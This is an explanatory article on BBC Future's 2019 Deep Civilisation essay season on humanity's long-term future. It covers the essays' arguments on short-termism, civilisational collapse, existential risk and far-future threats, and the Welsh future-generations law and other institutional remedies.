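# Deep Civilisation: Richard Fisher's BBC Future series on humanity's long-term future

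## How the BBC series began and what it set out to do

Deep Civilisation was a season of essays on humanity's long-term past and future that ran on BBC Future, a BBC features website, from January to August 2019. Richard Fisher, the site's editor, commissioned the essays and wrote the first one. The other authors included risk researchers, philosophers, journalists and people who run long-term projects in art and engineering. They wrote on subjects ranging from the fall of past civilisations to how to build something that will last ten thousand years. The essays are described here from accounts by their authors, the authors' institutions and other commentators.

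### An editor trained in geology

BBC Future publishes features on science, health and technology for an international audience. In 2019 it won a Webby, an internet award, for its editorial writing. MIT News' *Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT announces 2019-20 fellowship class* lists Fisher as managing editor of BBC.com features by then, which put him in charge of the teams behind BBC Culture, the arts site, and BBC Reel, which makes short factual films, as well as BBC Future.

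Fisher studied geology at Durham University. While there, he noticed that he was having more fun reviewing DJ nights for a student website than working on his degree, so he decided to try to get paid for writing. He took a postgraduate course in magazine journalism at City University of London, then edited news and features at New Scientist before moving to the BBC. The Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, where he was a fellow in the academic year after the season, recounted this in a profile and wrote that he had kept a geologist's sense of time. It contrasted this sense with the cycles that most institutions run on: the four-year political term, the three-month financial quarter, and a news cycle that keeps getting shorter.

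Fisher told Tsubaki (2020), in *A scientist's opinion*, that much of the media, his own profession, is structurally unprepared to cover something like climate change. An editor can't easily fit a slow story onto a homepage that exists to report the past 24 hours. He suggested that news organisations let journalists write about the deep past and the further future, and reward them for it. He said this a year after the season, but it fairly describes what he had done at BBC Future.

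### Short-termism, deep time and two terms from philosophy

Short-termism means giving too much weight to the near future in decisions whose effects last much longer. A government that lets antibiotics become less effective because the harm will fall on later patients is probably being short-termist. A hospital that treats today's emergencies first is not, because it isn't giving the near future too much weight.

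Deep time covers the timescales of geology and the cosmos, from millions to billions of years. Fisher told Tsubaki that people can grasp even this to some extent by picturing their hominid ancestors and the end of the universe. Anders Sandberg, the researcher who wrote the season's spring finale, compared the past on his blog to the Grand Canyon under one's feet and the future to the sky above, which extends much further than the canyon does. He found the future "far more disturbing since it is moving and indefinite".

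An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* defines the second case slightly more strictly, requiring that the event curtail that potential "permanently and drastically". This is a much higher threshold than collapse, the breakdown of a state or society, which people may survive. The collapse of the western Roman Empire, for example, is not generally considered an existential catastrophe.

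Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time or, in its strong form, the key priority. Writing in 2023 for a British charity that campaigns for younger and future generations, Fisher described longtermists as quantitatively minded people who are struck by the number of people yet to be born and want to maximise the well-being of whoever lives in the long-term future. He did not count himself among them. He uses "the long view" as a general name for thinking across past and future generations, and regards longtermism as one version of it.

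The announced scope of the series was wider than longtermism, though Sandberg introduced it to readers of his blog as a series "about long-termism", and several of its authors worked on the questions that longtermists care about most.

### The launch and the opening essay

The fullest record of the launch comes from the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking. According to the text it reproduced, the series would look beyond the daily news and "widen the lens of our current place in time". Over the following months, it would explore "multi-generational thinking in all its forms" with the help of writers, researchers and artists. It would examine what matters in the broad sweep of human history, what that means for our descendants, and the hidden patterns that shape societies over the long term.

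That announcement makes a factual claim about hidden patterns in history, which historians can check and find wrong. It also invites people to think about their descendants, and that invitation isn't true or false but can be judged by whether it changes how people think and act. The season mixed the two freely, and an essay on how civilisations fall needs different scrutiny from an essay on what art can do for our sense of time.

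Fisher's opening essay, *The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat*, appeared in January 2019. It starts with his young daughter, who might live to see 2100, a year journalists cite constantly. Thinking of it as a date in her life made Fisher realise how seldom people take the long view in ordinary life, and he expected this neglect to have devastating effects. He was still using the example four years later. By then he had worked out that she would be 86 in 2100, and had noticed that nearly all the stories he came across about that year were about rising seas, extinctions or the end of jobs.

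The essay then turns to people and projects that might offer an antidote. The Long Now Foundation's summary mentions its own 10,000 Year Clock, a monument-sized mechanical clock; the philosopher Roman Krznaric, one of its research fellows; and *Longplayer*, a composition by the musician Jem Finer that is meant to play for a thousand years. Another project is the Future Library, for which Margaret Atwood and other authors submit books that nobody will read until 2114. According to Fisher, these thinkers all believe that civilisation will last only if people extend their "frame of reference in time". He ends by asking whether we could care enough about people we might never live to see.

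The foundation's choice of examples is unsurprising, since the essay featured its own clock and its own fellow. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, highlighted a different part of the essay. It reported that Fisher had discussed in detail the research paper *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, including all four of the broad paths the paper lays out for humanity's future. GCRI's director, Seth Baum, was the paper's lead author. Together, the two accounts suggest that the essay drew on both the arts and academic risk research, and the rest of the season took a similar approach.

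The claim that short-termism is the greatest threat to civilisation is bold and hard to test, because short-termism does its damage by letting other problems grow. In the MIT profile, Fisher named climate change, antibiotic resistance, inequality and poverty. For each problem, it is an open question how much of the failure to solve it comes from short-term thinking and how much from conflicts of interest between people alive now.

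In Fisher's own best example, a hypothetical politician seeking re-election represents coal-mining voters and knows that the world is moving towards renewable energy. This politician already has the longer frame of reference, but it doesn't help because the election comes before the benefits. Changing the incentives would help, but it isn't obvious how a very slow clock could do that unless it first changes what voters are willing to reward, and Fisher's argument depends on that step. Krznaric's contribution to the season, on redesigning democracy, addressed the incentives directly.

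### The essays and their authors

In the spring of 2019, Sandberg posted a list of the essays and was pleased that his came last, though a further piece on religion followed in August.

| | Essay | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The perils of short-termism | Richard Fisher | Short horizons and possible remedies |
| 2 | Technology in deep time | Tom Chatfield | How people and tools evolved together |
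| 3 | Are we on the road to civilisation collapse? | Luke Kemp | Past collapses as a guide to present risk |
| 4 | Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long-term | Roman Krznaric | Political institutions |
| 5 | Why catastrophes can change the course of humanity | Seth Baum | Catastrophes and humanity's long-term trajectory |
| 6 | How and why did religion evolve? | Brandon Ambrosino | The origins of religion |
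| 7 | Why the 'post-natural' age could be strange and beautiful | Lauren Holt | Human influence on nature and on our own biology |
| 8 | How art and culture can help us rethink time | Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke | Art as a route to long-term concern |
| 9 | How to build something that lasts 10,000 years | Alexander Rose | Very durable structures |
| 10 | Deep ethics | Simon Beard | Moral philosophy |
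| 11 | The simple rule that can help you predict the future | Tom Chatfield | Forecasting |
| 12 | Strange evolution | Mico Tatalovic | The future of life on Earth |
| 13 | Has humanity reached 'peak intelligence'? | David Robson | Human intelligence over time |
| 14 | The greatest long-term threats facing humanity | Anders Sandberg | Dangers on long timescales |

Researchers at institutes that study existential risk wrote five of the fourteen essays. Kemp, Holt and Beard worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which advertised their essays on its website. Baum ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and Sandberg was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

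Three more essays came from people whose work is to promote long-term thinking. Saltmarshe and Pembroke, who wrote one of them, had just founded the Long Time Project. Its aim, as quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *How Art and Culture Can Help Us Rethink Time* (2019), is to stretch people's capacity to care about the long term so that they take responsibility for it now. Rose, an industrial designer, was the Long Now Foundation's executive director. According to the foundation's *Alexander Rose*, he has worked on the 10,000 Year Clock with the computer scientist Danny Hillis since 1997. Krznaric wrote the third essay, which was about politics.

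Fisher, Ambrosino, Tatalovic and Robson were journalists. The remaining author, Chatfield, is a British philosopher who writes about technology. He is the only author with two essays on the list.

Chatfield's first essay is a good example of how the season used deep time. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Technology in Deep Time*, the essay treats technology as something that has evolved alongside people. Humans can deliberately improve and combine the things they have made, and better tools extend what people can think, which helps them improve the tools again. Our species is very young on the cosmic scale, yet this loop has let it change the Earth out of all proportion to its age. In Chatfield's phrase, technology put "something exponential" into the planet's history. So the essay uses the long timescale to make the present look strange, since a few thousand years of compounding technology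 is an abrupt event when set against billions of years.

Holt and Beard were academics writing for people who would not otherwise read them. Holt approached human influence through biology. People have always shaped the plants and animals around them, and Holt asked what nature and our own bodies would become if this continued far into the future. In the extract that CSER's *BBC: Why the 'post-natural' age could be strange and beautiful* (2019) reprinted, Holt's answer was that it would be strange, potentially beautiful and unlike anything we are used to. Judging by the passage that CSER posted, Beard's essay on ethics began with a television comedy about a dead philosophy professor.

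The opening essay had already drawn on several of these contributors or their work. It featured Krznaric, Rose's clock and the trajectories paper, which Sandberg co-wrote, as GCRI noted when Baum's essay came out. When BBC Future took the theme to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, Krznaric appeared again, alongside Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner for future generations, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, as CSER's *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019) mentions. The circle was fairly small. Its members disagreed about many things, but none of the fourteen titles suggests a case against looking so far ahead, such as the sceptic's argument that talk of the distant future distracts from people in need today.

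## The essays on collapse, catastrophe and the far future

Three of the season's essays dealt directly with how humanity's future might go wrong. Seth Baum asked how a global catastrophe would affect everyone who might have lived after it. Luke Kemp asked whether we can judge how much danger we are in from past collapses. Anders Sandberg wrote about threats in the far future, including the death of the Sun and many that would come after it.

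### Baum's essay and the four trajectories

Baum argued that we should judge a potential catastrophe by its effect on the long-term future as well as on people alive today. In a passage that GCRI quoted, he wrote that humanity may have an incredibly bright future, with expansion into space, if it avoids catastrophes or recovers from them, but that "if we fail, the harm could be permanent."

A disaster that killed billions of people would be horrific, but if humanity recovered over a few centuries, it might leave little trace a million years later. Whether the harm lasted would depend on what the survivors could do next, which the research paper behind Baum's essay covers in some detail.

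*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines a long-term trajectory as the path that human civilisation takes over the whole time it could exist. The paper counts any civilisation descended from today's population as human, even one run by machines that our descendants built. It sorts the possible paths into four types.

On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly recognisable to someone alive now. Baum and colleagues doubt that this can last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and major extinctions have happened often enough that an unchanged civilisation probably wouldn't survive until then. Technology and society are also changing quickly, and farming and industry have each transformed human life before. They admit that today's civilisation may be more durable than they think,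 though people living in it could just as easily overrate its durability. They also admit that "status quo" is a fuzzy category. Whether our world continues the status quo of a thousand years ago, or even of thirty, is a matter of interpretation, so the claim that the status quo won't last is partly true by definition.

Catastrophe trajectories include human extinction and disasters that leave survivors in a much reduced world. The authors think it would be hard for humanity to go extinct without a single decisive event, because some people might live on stored food even if dust from a nuclear war or an asteroid ruined harvests everywhere. They consider several of these trajectories possible but don't estimate the probability of any.

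On a technological transformation trajectory, radical new technology puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The three examples are AI, biotechnology that alters human nature, and nanotechnology that assembles products atom by atom. The authors called the AI of the time modest compared with what some researchers expected, and it has advanced a great deal since. They took seriously the proposal that AI could surpass people in important respects and then solve many of humanity's problems or cause mass destruction. They also discussed trajectories that fall below zero, in which so many lives become unbearable that, on some ethical views, it would be better if nobody were living them. An AI meant to improve people's experience might cause this by accident, because human psychology is hard to explain to a machine.

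The fourth type is astronomical, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth. Small colonies that depend on Earth would change little, because they would die with it. Self-sufficient colonies that founded further colonies could change a lot. The authors cite an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would mean billions of such planets in our galaxy.

If every colony founds new ones at a steady rate, growth is exponential. But a civilisation that makes the fullest use of the space it occupies can grow only at its edge. If the edge moves outwards at a fixed speed *v*, after a time *t* the civilisation fills a sphere with volume (4/3)π(*vt*)³. It therefore grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. Even this slower growth will probably end. The authors expect all stars to have stopped shining in about 10¹⁴ years, and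 proton decay to end matter in its current form in about 10³⁶ years.

Baum and colleagues think transformation or expansion may well happen eventually, as long as civilisation avoids catastrophe first, which is why Baum's essay was about catastrophes.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

Survivors would first need food and water. Most people now get both from systems that others run, so if those systems failed, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are often counted among the world's poorest, might be among the best off. Enough survivors would also have to live near each other to have children. Estimates of the minimum viable human population run from 150 to 40,000, which is too wide a range to help much. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia, but a group that small in a ruined environment could easily die out later from disease, disaster or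 fighting.

Farming would probably return. The first generations would remember that it works, and books would explain how. They might also have traditional crop varieties that yield far more than the plants early farmers started with. But industrial agriculture may have left them thin, salty soils and very little accessible phosphorus for fertiliser.

If they missed this early chance, they could wait a very long time for another. People have had roughly modern minds for 250,000 years or more, yet agriculture arose only in the present warm period between ice ages. Such periods occur about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000. Since one of the last three produced farming, the authors guess, as a starting point, that a third of them are suitable for farming, but they say three cases are too few to rely on.

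Industry is the harder step, since it arose independently only once, in Britain. Advanced farming civilisations in China, India, Greece and Rome never developed it. Historians have explained the British case by expensive labour and cheap energy, by the scientific culture of the Enlightenment, or by both. If industry needed all of these at once, that combination might never recur. Survivors would also find the most accessible fossil fuels already burned, though they would still have wind and rivers for power, and ruined cities full of processed metal. Baum and colleagues tentatively treat recovery and permanent loss as about equally likely once industry has gone.

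That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, and the authors drew their curve for the recovery of farming by hand to stress how tentative it was. But their conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers. Several philosophers have argued that preventing extinction should come first, because extinction would end all future generations. If everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, extinction is in a separate category only if lesser disasters have no lasting effects. (The authors use this view of welfare only as an illustration, and some of them reject it.) But survivors of some lesser disasters might never regain industry, so extinction risks "may not be categorically more important than large sub-extinction risks". Rejecting this conclusion would require being nearly certain that industry would return, and a single historical example can't justify that much confidence.

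### Kemp's essay and the ageing of states

Baum's argument is mostly about what follows a disaster, while Kemp's essay, *Are we on the road to civilisation collapse?*, was about how likely one is. According to CSER, Kemp argued that the fall of past civilisations can show how great the danger is now, and that the signs are getting worse. His argument holds only if the historical record shows a pattern that applies to us.

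In 2019 the largest published study, by Arbesman, covered only 42 empires and found that an empire was just as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Kemp (2024) recalls in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that he gathered a larger but still incomplete set of cases for the BBC essay. He then built MOROS, a database named after the Greek god of doom, from surveys of empires, an encyclopedia and other databases. It lists states, which Kemp defines as centralised institutions that coercively extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. He chose states because nobody agrees on when a "civilisation" begins or ends.

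Kemp and five co-authors used the data in *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), published in the journal PNAS. They analysed 324 MOROS states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, dates that *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) also gives. Washington State University's press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, gives five millennia instead, which fits the full database better than the part used in the study. The team also analysed 291 polities from Seshat, a historical database that archaeologists and historians maintain, as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes.

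Their method, survival analysis, is often used to study deaths among living things and failures in machines. For each age, researchers calculate what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is worth doing. If 1,000 states each face a 0.3% risk of ending every year, whatever their age, about 74% of those that exist at the start of any century will survive it. If another 1,000 each face a yearly risk of 0.1% in their first century and 0.5% after that, about 90% will survive the first century, but only 61% of those will survive the second.

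| Age in years | States left, constant risk | States left, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 740 | 905 |
| 200 | 548 | 548 |
| 300 | 406 | 332 |

The groups have the same number of survivors at age 200. But a state that has reached that age has a 74% chance of lasting another century if risk is constant, and a 61% chance if risk has risen.

The real states looked more like the second group. In both databases, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Human ageing is harsher, because our risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and hardly anyone passes 100, whereas some states have lasted a thousand years or more. Scheffer and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of resilience. Conquest, coups and droughts are the obvious causes of a state's end, but older states seem less able to withstand them. Two centuries is the age at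 which the risk stops rising, although the headline on Resilience mistakenly describes it as a shelf life. Kemp has since put the average lifespan of a state at 326 years.

The agreement between the databases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kemp used Seshat as a source for MOROS. A more recent database, Cliopatria, has nearly 700 large polities, most of which also lasted just a few centuries. But that comparison leaves out any polity that lasted less than 50 years. A typical lifespan also doesn't show whether risk rises with age.

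The low risk among young states may be partly an artefact of how Kemp chose which states to count. He includes a polity only if its institutions could work without the ruler's personal charisma, which could exclude states that fell apart along with their founders. That would make young states look safer than they were, though it would hardly explain a rise in risk lasting two centuries. If some states are sturdier from the start, the risk could later level off because the fragile ones collapse early. The average risk among the survivors can then stop climbing even while each state grows more vulnerable with age.

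A historian might worry more about what counts as an ending. A termination in MOROS can mean the breakdown of government, economy and society, but it can also mean Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp acknowledges that real collapses still need to be separated from changes of elite. He also left out 30 polities because he couldn't be sure they were states or couldn't date them well, including the Maya and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), two of the most famous collapse stories. The study is therefore decent evidence that pre-modern states became more likely to end as they aged, but much weaker evidence of how often societies collapsed, which was the question in Kemp's BBC title.

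### From ancient states to a global society

Even with a perfect record of pre-modern states, we couldn't determine how much risk we face now. When one of those states ended, others around it usually survived. There is only one global society, with no earlier example for comparison. It also isn't clear when it began, so we don't know its age and can't place it on the two-century curve.

Marten Scheffer, the study's lead author, has replied that the mechanisms that destabilised past societies are still at work. Perceived unfairness can still drive discontent and violence, as can scarcity made worse by extreme weather. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, goes further and calls the modern world an intensification of the past. The average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day in all forms, compared with 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds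 of the world's food energy. Most people now live in cities, which past collapses tended to hit harder than the countryside.

This is a good reason to look for the old weaknesses in modern societies, but it doesn't mean the old numbers still apply. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions only as potential mechanisms, and a table of lifespans can't show which of them did the harm. Intensification can also help, because a society with far more energy can ship grain to a region whose harvest has failed.

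Recovery times may be more useful for judging the present, because we can measure how fast a country recovers from a shock without first deciding how old it is. A complex system often recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. In a later BBC article that Resilience quotes, Kemp and colleagues gave the example of the Pueblo maize farmers of the American south-west, who took longer to recover from each of their crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. The example covers only four crises in one region.

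### When collapse was good for people

The title of Kemp's BBC essay presents collapse as something to fear. But four months later, in an essay for the online magazine Aeon, he argued that collapse has a bright past "but a dark future" (CSER, *Civilisational collapse has a bright past*, 2019). The Maya collapse took three centuries, and writing, trade and city life continued in places until after the Spanish arrived. When Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, ordinary people's tombs became richer. A provincial governor named Ankhtifi recorded that starving people ate their own children, but there is little convincing evidence of mass starvation, and he had an interest in exaggerating the crisis from which he claimed to have saved everyone. Sumerian peasants escaped heavy taxes and bondage when their state collapsed.

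Elites wrote most of the surviving accounts of collapse, so Kemp is right to distrust their gloom. But the shortage of other accounts also makes a happier version hard to prove. People who leave cities for the countryside leave few traces, and Kemp concedes in *Goliath’s Curse* that archaeologists often can't tell whether a city's residents moved away or died.

He gave four reasons to expect worse from a modern collapse:

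- People depend more on state infrastructure.
- They have lost basic survival skills, and groups and institutions now hold much of the knowledge that individuals once had.
- Weapons are far more destructive. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell.
- Tightly connected systems can pass failures on to one another.

The loss of skills is directly relevant to Baum's question about rebuilding, though Baum and colleagues have more confidence in libraries. Kemp cited the New York blackout of 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters, as his evidence that people depend on infrastructure. That example fits poorly with his later book, which treats mass panic in disasters as a myth.

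*Goliath's Curse* also avoids calling the societies it describes "civilisations". The word comes from the Latin *civilitas*, which implies restraint and good political conduct, and Kemp finds that a poor description of Rome, with its crucifixions, or of Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi whose priests sacrificed young women. He prefers "Goliath", meaning a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. His complaint is fair, since anyone who calls a society civilised is likely to see its fall as a loss, but a term that defines a society by domination biases the judgement in the opposite direction.

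Kemp's modern example of a beneficial collapse is Somalia. A decade after the dictatorship of Siad Barre fell in 1991, infant mortality was down by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%, and most indicators had improved even relative to neighbouring countries. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse, which Kemp blames mainly on the withdrawal of Western aid. But Barre's government was exceptionally brutal, and the collapse of a better one might harm people much more.

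According to Penguin's summary of *Goliath's Curse*, inequality and concentrated power weakened these societies from within before an outside shock brought them down, and the next collapse will probably be global, swift and irreversible. Inequality, a potential mechanism in the PNAS study, is the main cause of collapse in the book. The societies' lifespans can't support that claim on their own, so the case rests on the individual histories. Fisher, who had commissioned the 2019 essay, called the book "profound and mind-expanding" in an endorsement on Penguin's *Luke Kemp* page.

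Kemp also applies Fisher's favourite criticism to researchers of global risk, calling it useful but "short-termist" to take threats such as nuclear weapons and AI one at a time and look for technical solutions. He points out that new arms races began even after diplomacy had cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80%.

### Sandberg's very distant threats

Sandberg's essay covered much longer timescales. The second on his list, a billion years, is about three million times the average lifespan of a state in Kemp's data. The fullest published account of the essay is a review by Michael Ulrich, an enthusiast for copying human minds into machines. In *The Greatest Long-Term Threats Facing Humanity*, Ulrich describes six threats.

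Humanity would first have to outlast the typical mammal species, surviving ice ages, asteroid impacts and eruptions as well as dangers of its own making. In about a billion years the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for life, unless someone builds something like a giant sunshade. In about five billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen and swell into a red giant. In about 100 trillion years the last stars will fade, and survivors would need other sources of energy, perhaps fusion using gas giants, or radiation from black holes. Galaxies will also lose their structure over time, as stars and planets fall into the black holes at their centres. Matter itself may eventually decay, and Ulrich reports no known solution to this.

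Ulrich is unreliable on some of the astronomy. He says the Sun will expand far past the edge of the solar system, which is much too far, and he puts the decay of matter trillions of years away, whereas the trajectories paper that Sandberg co-wrote gives 10³⁶ years. He also adds his own view that merging with machines is the obvious answer to the earlier threats.

The list supports Baum's claim that the status quo can't last forever, but it calls for very little action from people alive now. Work on the sunshade, for example, doesn't need to start this century. Near-term catastrophe matters more, even to someone who cares mostly about the distant future, because humanity will never face the later threats if it dies out in the next few centuries.

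Sandberg wrote on his blog that there is "a fair bit of freedom" in shaping the deep future, but that shaping it isn't very easy. He also raised the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations even though stars formed and died long before humans existed. If a species could survive all this and spread between the stars, we might expect an older one to have done so already. Perhaps we are the first, or perhaps such expansion is much harder to sustain than it seems. Baum and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

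## The essays on politics, art, ethics and lasting structures

Getting through the next few centuries depends heavily on governments, but most politicians have to win another election within a few years. Roman Krznaric's essay was about changing the institutions politicians work in. Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke hoped art might change what people care about. Alexander Rose wrote about making things that last for 10,000 years.

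### Krznaric and "nobody's time"

*Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long-term* (Krznaric, 2019) argued that politicians fixated on the next election or the latest tweet neglect the rights of people who haven't been born. A commentary from the same month, *We urgently need "a politics for future generations"*, called its survey of political and cultural initiatives around the world the most exciting part. Krznaric then developed the case in a book, *The Good Ancestor* (2020), and in accompanying articles and interviews.

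Krznaric's main comparison comes from Australia, his home country. British colonisers took the continent under a doctrine called *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", despite the claims of the people living there. In *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, he told his interviewer, Henderson, that we now treat the future as *tempus nullius*, "nobody's time", and feel free to dump nuclear waste, ecological damage and technological risk in it.

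Krznaric (2020), in *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?*, says democracy has a "temporal design flaw". People not yet born can't vote, hardly any public institutions exist to protect them, and politicians gain little by helping them. In a TED talk available on the subtitling site Amara, he added that they have no influence in markets and can't protest as the suffragettes did.

He compares their position with that of women and slaves who once had no vote. The comparison works as a complaint about exclusion, but it's less helpful as a guide to reform. Women who won the vote could say what they wanted, but the people of 2120 can't, so someone alive now has to guess for them. Sometimes that's easy, since hardly anyone will want leaking nuclear waste. It's much harder to judge how much today's taxpayers should give up to build them a railway.

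Krznaric also uses population figures he took from Fisher. About 100 billion people have lived and died in the past 50,000 years, and 7.7 billion were alive when he wrote. If this century's birth rate continued, another 6.75 trillion would be born in the next 50,000 years. Nobody can know whether it will, but his argument doesn't depend on the full total, since the same rate would bring 135 billion births in the next thousand years alone.

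Krznaric argues that dictatorship is not the answer to short-sightedness among elected politicians. He cites the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which the scientist Jamie McQuilkin created to score countries on the environment and on long-term investment in health and education. Democracies score much higher than autocracies, with exceptions such as China and Singapore, although Britain came only 45th out of 122 countries. Democracies also tend to be richer, so the index can't show that voting is the reason for their higher scores, but it does make it hard to blame short-termism on elections alone.

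### How Wales represents people not yet born

Krznaric first proposes appointing guardians of the future, citing Wales as an example. Sophie Howe, the first future generations commissioner for Wales, appeared with him and Martin Rees at the 2019 Hay Festival.

Minnis (2026) describes Wales's 2015 law in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament, the Senedd. The law sets seven goals for the country and applies to 55 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards. Each body must set objectives that contribute to the goals, publish the steps it will take and report on its progress every year. It must also balance short-term needs against long-term ones and consider how to prevent problems before they occur.

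Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years to act as a guardian of future generations' interests. The commissioner advises public bodies and makes recommendations that they must take all reasonable steps to follow. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a "section 20 review", an investigation into whether a body is safeguarding future people's ability to meet their own needs. Howe carried out two, one on how public bodies buy goods and services and one on the Welsh Government.

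The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can't use a review to overturn a decision, and can't intervene in planning decisions at all. Krznaric told Henderson that Howe herself acknowledged that the post lacked power.

### What the Welsh law has changed

Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales in 2023, published a report with 50 recommendations in 2025. *Cymru Can* (2026) reported that 89% of the public bodies had responded, adopting 22% of the recommendations and accepting 30%. All 13 of the local boards that bring together councils, health services and others are now assessing the risks of climate change, up from half before the 2025 report. Thirty-two bodies have agreed to work out how much they spend on prevention, and Walker's office has been doing this with five of them.

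These are the commissioner's own counts of his influence, and most concern plans and promises. A council, for example, can assess its flood risk and still build in the wrong place. According to the government's 2025 report on national well-being, which the briefing also cites, some environmental measures had improved and certain pay gaps had narrowed, but healthy life expectancy had fallen and many goals were off track. These results don't prove the law has failed, because Wales might have done worse without it.

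The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee was more critical. Its inquiry report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), found that progress had been slow and mixed and that few members of the public knew about the law. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), public bodies were still putting short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, which the law was meant to stop. During the inquiry, committee member Mick Antoniw warned that the law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

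The committee also found a problem with the commissioner's independence. Ministers appoint and fund the commissioner, who is supposed to investigate them, and an accounting rule stops him from saving money for reviews. The committee wants the next government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund him instead, and letting him start legal challenges. It asked for a draft review of the law by June 2027 and for changes before the 2030 election. Plaid Cymru, whose manifesto commitments Walker's briefing discusses, has promised a review.

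A dispute over the M4 motorway at Newport showed the limits of the post that autumn. On the morning of 6 October, Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that Walker had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and reminded them that an earlier plan for a relief road had been rejected. Ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements the same day (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road*, 2026).

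*In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) quotes a BBC report that the options could include a new motorway. Ames also points out that the preceding review left out tolls and other charges for drivers because the government wasn't pursuing them. Labour then renewed its support for the relief road, and campaigners told Mansfield (*Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*, 2026) that the financial and environmental concerns behind its cancellation hadn't gone away. The law may have given the environmental concerns more weight, but the cost alone was a reason to cancel.

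Walker may still get his way, because a study isn't a decision to build. In November he opened a new investigation, which the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) calls Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy. He has also asked for a halt to AI data centres across Wales, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. He can argue publicly on both subjects, but others will make the decisions.

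### Planning a town from 2060

Krznaric thinks democracies need more than guardians. He favours citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study an issue and recommend what to do. He is especially keen on Future Design, a Japanese movement founded by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo.

Residents first discuss their town's plans as themselves. They then put on ceremonial robes and imagine living in 2060 at their current age. In early versions, one group spoke for the present and another for 2060, but this caused tension between the groups, so organisers now usually ask everyone to take both roles. Krznaric reports that multiple studies found people favoured much more transformative plans after this exercise. In economists' terms, their discount rate falls, meaning they give more weight to benefits far in the future.

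People playing residents of 2060 would probably favour the interests of 2060, so the more important test is whether they'll accept sacrifices when they go back to being themselves. The small town of Yahaba, which began its experiments in 2015, used the method to discuss its decaying water system, and residents agreed to a 6% rise in water rates. People alive now have to pay that increase, although Krznaric doesn't compare Yahaba with a similar town that held ordinary meetings. In 2019 the mayor opened an office to use the method across local government.

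Future Design also addresses a problem that a commissioner can't solve. Fisher's coal-country politician knows what needs to be done for the long term but would lose votes by doing it. A commissioner can criticise that politician, but an assembly might persuade some of the voters.

### Art as a way to care about the future

Saltmarshe and Pembroke start from the voters too. In the founding text of their Long Time Project, which they wrote in 2018 and Climate-KIC republished as *The Long Time* (2020), they call culture society's "operating system". In their view, it shapes how people feel and whom they empathise with, and politics, science and economics develop on top of it. They conclude that people who can care about the distant future will behave differently now, and that art can help them to care. They had already borrowed Krznaric's idea of empty time in this text, and were looking forward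 to BBC Future's coming season.

They propose five "long-term paths" for artists and others to explore:

| Path | What it tries to change | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deep time | Awe at the history of the Earth and the universe | A soundscape that includes radiation left over from the Big Bang |
| Multigenerational emotions | Feeling for descendants we will never meet | The Iroquois principle of acting for seven generations, or about 140 years |
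| Legacy stance | The wish to leave something good behind, and the belief that one can | Medieval cathedrals, which took generations to build |
| Mortality consciousness | Willingness to face our own deaths | Death doulas, who help people to die well |
| Interconnected worldviews | A sense of belonging to the wider living world | *Treehugger*, a virtual-reality journey inside a giant sequoia |

Their evidence consists of examples like these. They cite no study that checked whether visitors to *Treehugger* went on to vote, spend or save differently. They admit they have only "a hunch" that people ignore the world after their deaths because they can't face dying. But someone who has just accepted that life is short could easily decide to enjoy the present instead.

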